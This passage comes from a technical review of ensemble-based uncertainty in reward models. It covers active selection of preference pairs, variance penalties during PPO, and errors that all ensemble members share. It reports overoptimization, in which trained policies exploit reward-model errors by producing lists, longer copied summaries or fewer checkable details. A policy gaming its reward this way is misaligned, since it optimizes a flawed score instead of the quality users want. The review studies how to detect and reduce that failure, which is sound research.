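Rounded variance clearly lost to random choice on highway merging, although Shin and colleagues conclude that it beat random choice on all five tasks and is the best measure. MI has the higher average only because of its result on the kitchen task. When they switched to the interquartile mean, which gives extreme runs less weight, the kitchen scores became 139 for rounded variance and 103 for MI. Each score comes from three runs, too few to tell the two measures apart.

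The source of the predictions made a larger difference. When Shin and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a single network with dropout, the five-task average was 72 for rounded variance and 69 for MI, both well below random choice. But dropout did better than the ensemble when they trained the policy with a different algorithm, so this finding also depends on the setup.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reached a different conclusion about the measures. They tested MI, rounded variance and the entropy of the mean with five ways of representing uncertainty, including a five-member ensemble and dropout. Only MI did at least as well as random choice with all five. They used 12 tasks from the same benchmark collection, with 60 labels per task and 12 runs, and judged each reward model by how well it predicted held-out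 preferences.

The simulated annotators may explain the difference. In the experiments by Shin and colleagues, the annotator always prefers the movement with the higher true reward. The true p is then 0 or 1, so a prediction near 0.5 can only come from epistemic uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik draw each answer at random from the Bradley-Terry model. Two movements with almost equal rewards then behave like Pair A, and rounding makes them look like strong disagreement. Neither paper tests this explanation, but human annotators are closer to the noisy simulated annotator.

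Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution over the reward model's parameters. It updates this distribution after each label with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers often use to track moving objects. To limit computation, the filter works with 200 directions in parameter space instead of all the parameters. The method can then sample as many reward models as needed from the distribution, and the main experiments used 100.

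PreferenceEKF learned at least as fast as the four alternatives, even when it could draw only five models, and it ran about five times as fast as the ensemble. But the reward models had just two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik leave open whether the approach would work for language models. None of the five methods predicted the labels well when they came from crowd workers with differing preferences.

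### Selecting comparisons of text

Gleave and Irving ran the loop on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They had 92,858 labeled comparisons and hid each label until the selection rule chose that comparison. At each step they drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the label of the pair whose predicted probabilities had the highest variance across ensemble members. Over five runs, the model was not significantly more accurate after 4,096 labels than with random selection. Uncertainty sampling brought no significant gain either.

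They considered three explanations: poor uncertainty estimates, a poor selection rule, or a pool in which all pairs were about equally informative. The weak rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error suggested that the uncertainty estimates were poor.

A rough calculation shows that such a correlation helps little in choosing pairs. The highest of 16 normally distributed scores is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. At the highest reported correlation, 0.36, the error on the selected pair would be only about 0.6 standard deviations above average. With three ensemble members, the correlation was 0.25, so the error would be about 0.4 standard deviations above average.

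The experiment also had little room to show a benefit. Even when Gleave and Irving trained a model of this size on all the comparisons, its choices matched the annotators' on just 62% of test pairs. They suspect that members fine-tuned from one language model are too alike, which is plausible, but the result doesn't establish it. They note that random choice may simply be hard to beat on summaries.

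### Batches that repeat themselves

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) uses the same Reddit data and describes another obstacle. Its ensemble consists of small networks on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. Retraining after every label is impractical at this scale, so each round selects 320 pairs at once. When Melo and colleagues selected pairs by MI alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and the model predicted preferences no better than with randomly chosen pairs. Selecting by MI alone did improve predictions on news articles, which were not in the pool.

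Scoring each pair separately overstates the information in a batch. One label on Pair D provides 0.114 bits on average. Ten labels on copies of D would provide about 0.66 bits together, not 1.14, because the later labels mostly confirm the earlier ones.

In principle, one could compute the MI between the model and all the labels in a batch, but the number of possible combinations is enormous. A small ensemble also couldn't provide a good estimate. Learning which of five equally plausible members is right provides at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. At Pair D's rate, about 20 labels would provide that much information, and each batch has 320.

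Melo and colleagues instead add a bonus for prompts unlike those already selected. With their settings, the score of a pair with prompt x is

MI + β · [log d(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)].

The distance d(x) is larger for more isolated prompts. It is proportional to the distance between the prompt and its 13th nearest neighbor, measured in the language model's representations. The count n(x) is the number of prompts in that neighborhood that already have labels or are in the current batch. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, and β is 0.01.

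The first selected neighbor lowers a pair's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.0033. MI is 0.059 nats for Pair C and 0.041 for Pair B. If their prompts were equally isolated, C would therefore score below B once the batch included three of C's neighbors and none of B's. The MI values stay fixed until the next retraining, but n(x) changes after every selection, which keeps the batch varied.

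The combined rule needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, to predict preferences equally well. Neither MI nor the bonus did as well alone. Replacing MI with total uncertainty made the results much worse, as expected when annotators often disagree. With language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the combined rule still saved 31% to 33% of labels on Reddit posts and MI alone still had no advantage, so variety evidently still matters with better language models.

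Melo and colleagues describe Gleave and Irving's rule as mutual information, but it was the variance of the probabilities. Redundancy is probably not the main reason the rule failed, because Gleave and Irving chose one pair at a time from 16 random candidates, which limits how often similar prompts can follow one another.

### Discarding the easy cases

Total uncertainty was useful for process reward models, which judge whether each step of a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble of heads on a shared language model. They sent a solution to a stronger AI model for labeling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads disagreed with a standard deviation above 0.005 or the average prediction was less than 95% confident.

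With a pool of 100,000 solutions, this rule needed labels for half of them to match a model trained on the whole pool. At that point it was 3.3 percentage points ahead of random choice. Using disagreement or low confidence alone gave worse results than using both. When Duan and colleagues used only disagreement, results improved as they added heads, up to about 32, which is far more than most preference ensembles have.

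They call low confidence a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, but the average prediction reflects total uncertainty. Low confidence probably helps here because a step in a proof or calculation is either right or wrong, so an average near 0.5 mostly indicates epistemic uncertainty. In preference data, an average near 0.5 often means that people disagree.

The thresholds are also so loose that all four test pairs would meet both, even Pair A, whose standard deviation is 0.014. The rule mainly discards easy cases rather than selecting the most informative ones. When Duan and colleagues applied it to about a million more solutions, it discarded 47% of them. A model they trained on 256,000 of the remaining solutions did better than one trained on 256,000 solutions from the full set.

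### Pairs with a large predicted gap

When each prompt has many candidate responses, researchers must also choose which two to compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tests several rules for this choice. It uses about 60,000 prompts, each with responses from 30 language models, which gives 435 possible pairs per prompt. An ensemble of reward heads gives each response a range of plausible rewards, equal to the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

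Take four invented responses to one prompt, with these ranges:

| Response | Lowest plausible reward | Highest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| X | 0 | 3 |
| Y | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Z | −3.5 | −2.5 |

The rules choose different pairs:

- **InfoMax** selects the pair with the widest bounds on its preference probability. This is X and Y, with bounds of 0.18 and 0.99.
- **Double Thompson sampling** draws a random reward from each response's range and picks the response with the highest draw. It then draws again until a different response comes out on top. Here it always compares W and X, the only two that could be the best.
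- **Double reversed Thompson sampling** picks the highest response in one set of draws and the lowest in another. It compares Z with either W or X.
- **DeltaUCB** selects the pair with the highest upper bound on its preference probability. This is X and Z, where the upper bound is 0.998.

Double Thompson sampling, which Dwaracherla and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, is suited to finding the best response without using labels on poor ones. A response with a wide range of estimated rewards has more chances to rank first, so uncertainty still affects which responses are chosen, except when a response is clearly worse than the others.

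DeltaUCB and double reversed Thompson sampling both favor pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. The bounds on the preference probability for X and Z are 0.92 and 0.998, so a rule that selects pairs by disagreement about probabilities would not select this pair.

An AI judge labeled the selected pairs. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, a policy by direct preference optimization (DPO). They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2 and the policies on four benchmarks. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last rule in the table, DeltaQwen, needs no labels because it always pairs a response from a small Qwen model with one from a much larger Qwen model and assumes that the larger model's response is better.

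| Rule | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For training a policy, the rules that favor large gaps did far better than random choice, while InfoMax and double Thompson sampling did worse. With the large-gap rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs outperformed 60,000 random ones. *ActiveUltraFeedback* attributes this to a cleaner training signal. DPO makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, which presumably teaches more when one response is clearly better.

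Little of this benefit comes from learning from annotators, since the reward model could already predict most of the labels. DeltaQwen is the clearest example, because it gave the best policy without any labels but by far the worst reward model. The benefit also depends on the algorithm used to train the policy. Choosing comparisons at random worked much better with two other algorithms than with DPO, though only on large datasets.

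For training a reward model, the rules differ much less, apart from DeltaQwen. InfoMax beat random choice by 0.019, just under the 0.02 that *ActiveUltraFeedback* treats as significant. When repeated with five seeds, the large-gap rules gave average improvements of 0.277 and 0.282, about level with random choice, although their earlier results had appeared better than InfoMax's. They kept their advantage in training policies, at 0.114 and 0.101.

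InfoMax's bounds combine separate ranges for the two rewards, so they can be too wide, as in *RewardUQ*. InfoMax therefore doesn't quite test interval width as measured across ensemble members.

### How much the measure matters

None of these experiments compares variance of probabilities, interval width and MI as ways of selecting preference comparisons with the same ensemble, so nobody knows how much the choice affects the number of labels needed. The effect is probably small, because in an ensemble of five the three measures rank most pairs with similar average predictions in much the same order. By comparison, the variety bonus reduced the number of labels needed on Reddit posts by a third with the same uncertainty measure. Selecting pairs to suit the policy instead of the reward model more than doubled the policy's improvement.

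MI is still a sensible default for training a reward model on human comparisons, because it takes no more computation and gives low scores to pairs like A. Measures that score A and D alike, such as rounded variance and the entropy of the mean, are a mistake with noisy labels. Random choice has been hard to beat on text, so part of every batch is also worth selecting at random. Those labels show whether active selection is helping and serve as test data that the selection rule hasn't skewed.

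## Lowering uncertain rewards during training, and errors that all members share

Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce responses that score well, so the policy tends to produce ones that the reward model overrates. Lowering a response's reward when the ensemble members' scores for it differ removes some of these errors, and several experiments found gains from this. Several rules for lowering rewards exist, and they can favor different responses even when applied to the same set of scores. None of them helps when all members overrate a response by the same amount, because their scores then agree.

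### Scoring one response at a time

Interval width, the variance of probabilities and mutual information (MI) all describe a comparison between two responses, but PPO needs one number for each response the policy generates. Using these measures in PPO therefore requires a fixed reference response for each prompt, such as one the policy generated before training. Each ensemble member then predicts the probability that people prefer the new response to the reference.

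This approach has a problem because the preference probability saturates. Suppose five members score a new response 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points above the reference. The interval for the preference probability is [0.50, 0.98], a width of 0.48. If the policy improves and every member's score rises by four points, the members disagree about the reward as much as before, but the width falls to 0.02. The width therefore stops reflecting disagreement once the policy has moved far from where it started, which is when overrated responses are most likely. A more recent reference would help, but measuring disagreement on the reward scale is simpler.

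On the reward scale, the arbitrary offset in each member's rewards has to go first. How much harm offsets do depends on the rule:

- **Mean reward:** offsets add the same constant to the mean for every response to a prompt, which doesn't affect how they compare.
- **Lowest member:** if the offsets are large compared with the real disagreement, the member with the lowest offset always gives the lowest reward. The other four members then have no effect.
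- **Variance:** offsets add their own variance, which is the same for every response, plus twice their covariance with the real disagreement, which is not. Suppose the offsets are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and one member rates a response 2.5 points higher than the other four do. The real variance is 1. The variance of the raw rewards is 5 if that member has the highest offset and 1 if it has the lowest.

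Subtracting each member's reward for the reference response removes the offset exactly but introduces that member's error on the reference. If errors on different responses are independent and equally large, this doubles the variance. Subtracting the average over k reference responses multiplies it by only 1 + 1/k. Eisenstein and colleagues introduced an alternative, a training penalty that needs no reference response.

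### What each rule favors

Take four invented responses to one prompt, with each member's reward measured relative to the reference.

| Response | Members' rewards | Mean | Lowest | Median | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| F | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
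| G | −0.4, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| H | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.02 | 1.19 | 0.4 |

The mean favors E, the lowest member favors F, the median favors G, and the mean minus half the variance favors H.

The lowest member's reward corresponds to the lower end of the interval for the preference probability, which is 0.75 for F and 0.73 for H. The largest difference between members is the interval's width on the reward scale. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) discards or penalizes responses for which this difference exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 3 removes E and leaves F and G tied for the highest mean, while a threshold of 1 leaves only H.

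F and G are mirror images, so they have the same variance and the same largest difference, but they matter quite differently when training a policy. Training pushes the policy toward high scores, so a single unusually high score is more likely than a single unusually low one to be a mistake that the policy has found. Using the lowest member's score ignores the high outlier in F and relies entirely on the low outlier in G. This protects against overrated responses, but it also lets one badly trained member block good responses by scoring them too low.

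The lowest-member rule also becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. For normally distributed rewards, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

With a variance penalty, the right multiplier λ depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling all the rewards doubles their mean but quadruples their variance, so a λ that works for one reward model may be far too small or too large for another. In the table, λ = 0.5 puts H first, while λ = 0.1 leaves the four responses in the same order as their mean rewards. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this dependence on scale.

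### The first tests of the rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic comparison on language models. Overoptimization means that the score from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. To avoid the cost of human annotation, they measured true quality with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, which they also used to label the training comparisons. Each ensemble had five smaller members of the same size (7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters) that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

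They optimized against each ensemble using PPO and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They used values of n up to 12,500. With 44-million-parameter members, all three rules for combining rewards (mean, lowest member, and mean minus a multiple of the variance) improved the final best-of-n score over a single reward model. The gain was about 30% with clean labels and 70% to 75% with noisy ones. Overoptimization still occurred only when the mean was used with noisy labels.

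The choice of rule mattered more in PPO. The table shows how often, with noisy labels, the judge preferred responses obtained with an ensemble to those obtained with a single reward model.

| Size of members | Method | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

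The PPO figures varied by three to four points depending on which single reward model was the opponent. The lowest-member rule scored 57.9% in PPO with the smallest models, about the same as the variance penalty. Both rules fully prevented overoptimization in PPO only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

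This experiment was favorable to ensembles. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random makes every preference look weaker but doesn't change which response is better, so it doesn't give the members a systematic error in common. Human annotators may make systematic errors, for example if they skim long answers and give them too much credit.

### Thresholds and diverse adapters

Lou and colleagues trained three ensemble members with 8 billion parameters each on ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Ratings are absolute labels, so offsets are not a problem. They used arithmetic problems as examples of unfamiliar input, and the largest difference between members was much higher on these than on ordinary prompts. Discarding responses with large differences made the remaining predictions more accurate.

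In their PPO experiment, penalizing responses above an uncertainty threshold raised the policy's win rate against its starting point from the 60.2% it reached without a threshold. The result is weaker evidence for this measure than it appears, because the uncertainty used seems to be the variance that a single model predicts for its own reward. That variance reflects how much the ratings themselves vary, so it is closer to aleatoric uncertainty.

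Zhai and colleagues combined an uncertainty penalty with the LoRA ensemble whose members they had trained to differ. This makes sense because a penalty on disagreement can't lower a response's reward if the members are too similar to disagree about it. But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that adapters on one language model still share its pretraining.

### Dividing by the variance

The penalties described so far lower the reward of an uncertain response. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward unchanged and multiply the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its reward. The policy can then change the probability of a response freely if the ensemble members agree on its reward, but only a little if they don't. For each combination of policy and reward model, the researchers trained 80 policies with this method and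 80 with ordinary PPO. The policies trained with the weighted penalty varied less in quality.

Their formula for the best policy under this penalty needs a correction. With starting policy π₀, reward R and variance σ², they give the policy as proportional to π₀ · exp(R/(βσ²)). Under this formula, adding the same constant to every reward changes the policy, even though it doesn't change which responses are better. For example, with β = 1, two responses with a reward of 1 and variances of 1 and 2 have exponents of 1 and 0.5, which favors the more certain one. Subtracting 2 from both rewards changes the exponents to −1 and −0.5, which favors the less certain one. Solving the problem with the constraint that probabilities sum to 1 gives an exponent of (R − c)/(βσ²), up to a constant, where c is a baseline for the prompt. The training runs are unaffected because they use the weighted penalty directly.

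The paper in which Banerjee and colleagues measured reward variance on RewardBench includes such a baseline. It replaces each reward with

(R − c)/σ²,

where c is the average reward for the prompt, weighted by 1/σ². They prove that, for small changes to the policy, moving each response's probability in proportion to this score minimizes the chance of ending up with a worse policy than the starting one. The proof assumes normally distributed errors that average zero for every response. This simple form of the score also treats errors on different responses as independent.

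For the four invented responses, c is 1.22 and the scores are 0.39 for E, 0.38 for F and G, and −1.14 for H. So dividing by the variance moves probability away from H, the response that the variance penalty favors most. H is the baseline because its reward is almost certain, and the other three probably beat it. Spreading the probability taken from H over three uncertain responses limits the damage if one of them is overrated.

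Banerjee and colleagues compared three versions of PPO, using the reward from one of 20 heads and the variance across the other 19. They evaluated the trained policies with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. The table gives the estimated probability that the trained policy was no better than the starting one, at two limits on the KL divergence between them.

| Policy | KL limit | Plain reward | Reward − 0.1 × variance | Divided by variance |
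|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.148 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8 | 0.378 | 0.372 | 0.247 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.267 | 0.070 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 0.643 | 0.623 | 0.047 |

Dividing by the variance clearly did best on Qwen, while subtracting it made almost no difference. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the penalty used λ = 0.1, which barely changes the rewards and so can't be expected to change the policy. The paper calls this the best setting from Coste and colleagues, but they found that 0.5 worked best for best-of-n sampling and also used 0.5 in the PPO results above. Still, in simplified simulations with known errors, raising λ to 1 made the risk higher than with no penalty.

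The size of the gain on Qwen is also hard to explain. When the researchers solved the problem exactly for sets of 16 candidate responses, the best possible weighting reduced the risk only from 0.29 to about 0.24. Those figures are for single prompts, while the PPO figures average over 128, so they aren't directly comparable, but something besides the theory may be contributing to the gain. The paper also reports the number of Qwen runs inconsistently, as 20 in the text and 60 to 69 in a table.

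Dividing by a variance estimated from a small ensemble can do harm, because a response whose estimated variance is close to zero by chance gets a very large weight. In the simulations, the risk was 0.034 when variance was ignored and 0.008 with the exact variances. Estimates from five members gave 0.023, but estimates from three gave 0.052, which is worse than ignoring variance. The PPO runs limit these weights by raising the lowest tenth of the variances to a common minimum.

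### What disagreement leaves out

All of these rules rely on disagreement to reveal error. As in the simulated drilling worlds, reducible error is the squared bias plus the variance between training runs, and disagreement reflects only the variance. For rewards, suppose each member overrates a response by B + d, where B is the same for all members and d is an independent error with mean 0 and variance s². The expected squared error of the mean reward is then

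B² + s²/M.

The spread of the members estimates s² and contains no information about B. Adding members shrinks the second term but not the first. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for the trained policy. As an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy converges to the best policy for the biased average reward, not for the true reward.

Partly shared errors cause the same problem to a lesser degree. If each member's error has variance v and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean reward has variance v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M). Someone who assumes the errors are independent would estimate this by dividing the variance observed across members by M, which gives only v(1 − ρ)/M on average. With five members, the true variance is six times this estimate when ρ is 0.5 and 21 times when ρ is 0.8.

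Shared errors have several sources. Members trained on the same comparisons have the same gaps in their data. Jeevankumar and colleagues give the example of an ensemble trained on one hospital's scans that then has to read images from another scanner. Another source they identify is models that are too simple. For example, a model that can only produce smooth maps blurs a narrow vein of ore in the same way every time it is trained. Shared pretraining is another source in reward models, and its effect can be measured.

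### Different pretraining, same mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues built 25 reward models from five pretraining runs, so the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning can be separated. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts, and other reward models then scored its choices. The model that picked the summaries gave them an average reward of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models with the same pretraining gave the chosen summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would therefore detect less than half of the overrating that models with different pretraining detect. Even models with different pretraining probably miss some of the overrating, because all the models learned from the same comparisons.

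They then built five-member ensembles of each kind and tried four rules. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen response to an ordinary one from the starting policy. The chosen response was the best of 64 summaries or the best of 32 replies from a chat assistant.

| Rule | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Chat, same pretraining | Chat, different pretraining |
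|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean − standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Lowest member | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model scored 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on chat. Giving ensemble members different pretraining improved the summary result by 1.5 to 2.7 points, usually more than the choice of rule for combining their scores did. The rule mattered more for chat, where the plain mean was best. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only on summaries with smaller reward models. These results support penalizing disagreement much less strongly than the PPO results from Coste and colleagues do, perhaps because choosing among 32 or 64 responses gives little opportunity to exploit a single member's mistakes.

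Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles, and diverse pretraining reduced the drop in summary scores but did not prevent it. Using the smallest reward models (220 million parameters), Eisenstein and colleagues relaxed the KL penalty on the summarization policy from 0.03 to 0.01. The larger model's average score for the summaries fell from −0.46 to −1.78 when a single reward model guided training. When the mean of an ensemble guided training, the score fell from −0.46 to −1.31 if the members shared their pretraining, and from −0.34 to −0.82 if their pretraining differed.

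The larger model was trained on the same comparisons, so it may share the ensemble's errors. Evaluating the policies with a language model that was not trained on those comparisons showed more overoptimization. Shared errors can therefore make an evaluation of an ensemble look too good, just as they make the ensemble's own uncertainty look too low.

One remaining error was that the chat policy learned to write lists. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and rejected responses in the preference data, but in roughly half of the policy's responses after training. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more from the original. For news summaries, where the reward measured consistency with the article, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could contradict the article. These changes appeared both when the policy trained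 against the whole ensemble and when it trained against individual members, although only three of the five members produced the increase in lists.

Penalizing disagreement may even raise the proportion of remaining errors that all members share. Coste and colleagues found that, with noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times during PPO with the mean reward but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. The penalty kept the policy away from responses that the members disagreed on, so the overrated responses that remain are mostly those that all members overrate. Low variance at the end of training is therefore not good evidence that the rewards are accurate.

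### Why another measure doesn't help

Suppose every member gives a response three undeserved points for being a list. In Pair B, where the members' reward gaps range from −0.85 to 0.85, this would add three points to every member's reward for the first response if that response were a list.

| Measure | Before | After adding 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of reward gaps | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Interval width | 0.40 | 0.08 |
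| Variance of probabilities | 0.0200 | 0.0009 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.059 | 0.012 |
| Entropy interval (bits) | 0.12 | 0.34 |

The variance of the gaps doesn't change. Width, MI and the variance of probabilities all fall, so the ensemble looks more certain because of the mistake. The entropy interval rises, but only because the predictions have moved away from 0.5, and it would rise just as much if the response deserved the three points.

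That last point applies to every measure in the table. Each uses only the members' predictions, which are the same whether or not the extra points are deserved. No formula based only on those predictions, including width, variance and entropy, can separate the two cases.

Jiménez and colleagues make the general version of this argument in a position paper whose title calls methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete". The argument applies to more than bias, because members that differ only in their seeds also share any error from their one dataset, and that error acts much like B.

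One reply is to define epistemic uncertainty as the spread between training runs. The estimates are then complete apart from sampling error, but low uncertainty no longer implies a small error, and the size of the error is what matters in policy training. A better reply is that an incomplete estimate can still be useful. Ensembles improved policies in these experiments, and spread tracked reducible error fairly well in the simulated drilling world. However, that correlation was measured across every point on a regular grid, while a policy trained with a disagreement penalty selects responses with high scores and little disagreement. The correlation is probably much weaker for those responses.

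Reducing or detecting shared error requires information beyond the members' predictions. More varied pretraining helps somewhat. Members can agree on unfamiliar responses just because they extrapolate in the same way, so Eisenstein and colleagues suggest methods that also account for how far a response is from the training comparisons.

Collecting new human labels on the policy's own responses is the most direct check for errors that all members share. Suppose the ensemble predicts that people will prefer the trained policy's responses to the reference responses 90% of the time, but they do so only 60% of the time. With 100 comparisons on different prompts, the observed share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 30 points would be obvious. This comparison measures the average error over many prompts. Finding out which individual responses the ensemble overrates would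 take far more labels.
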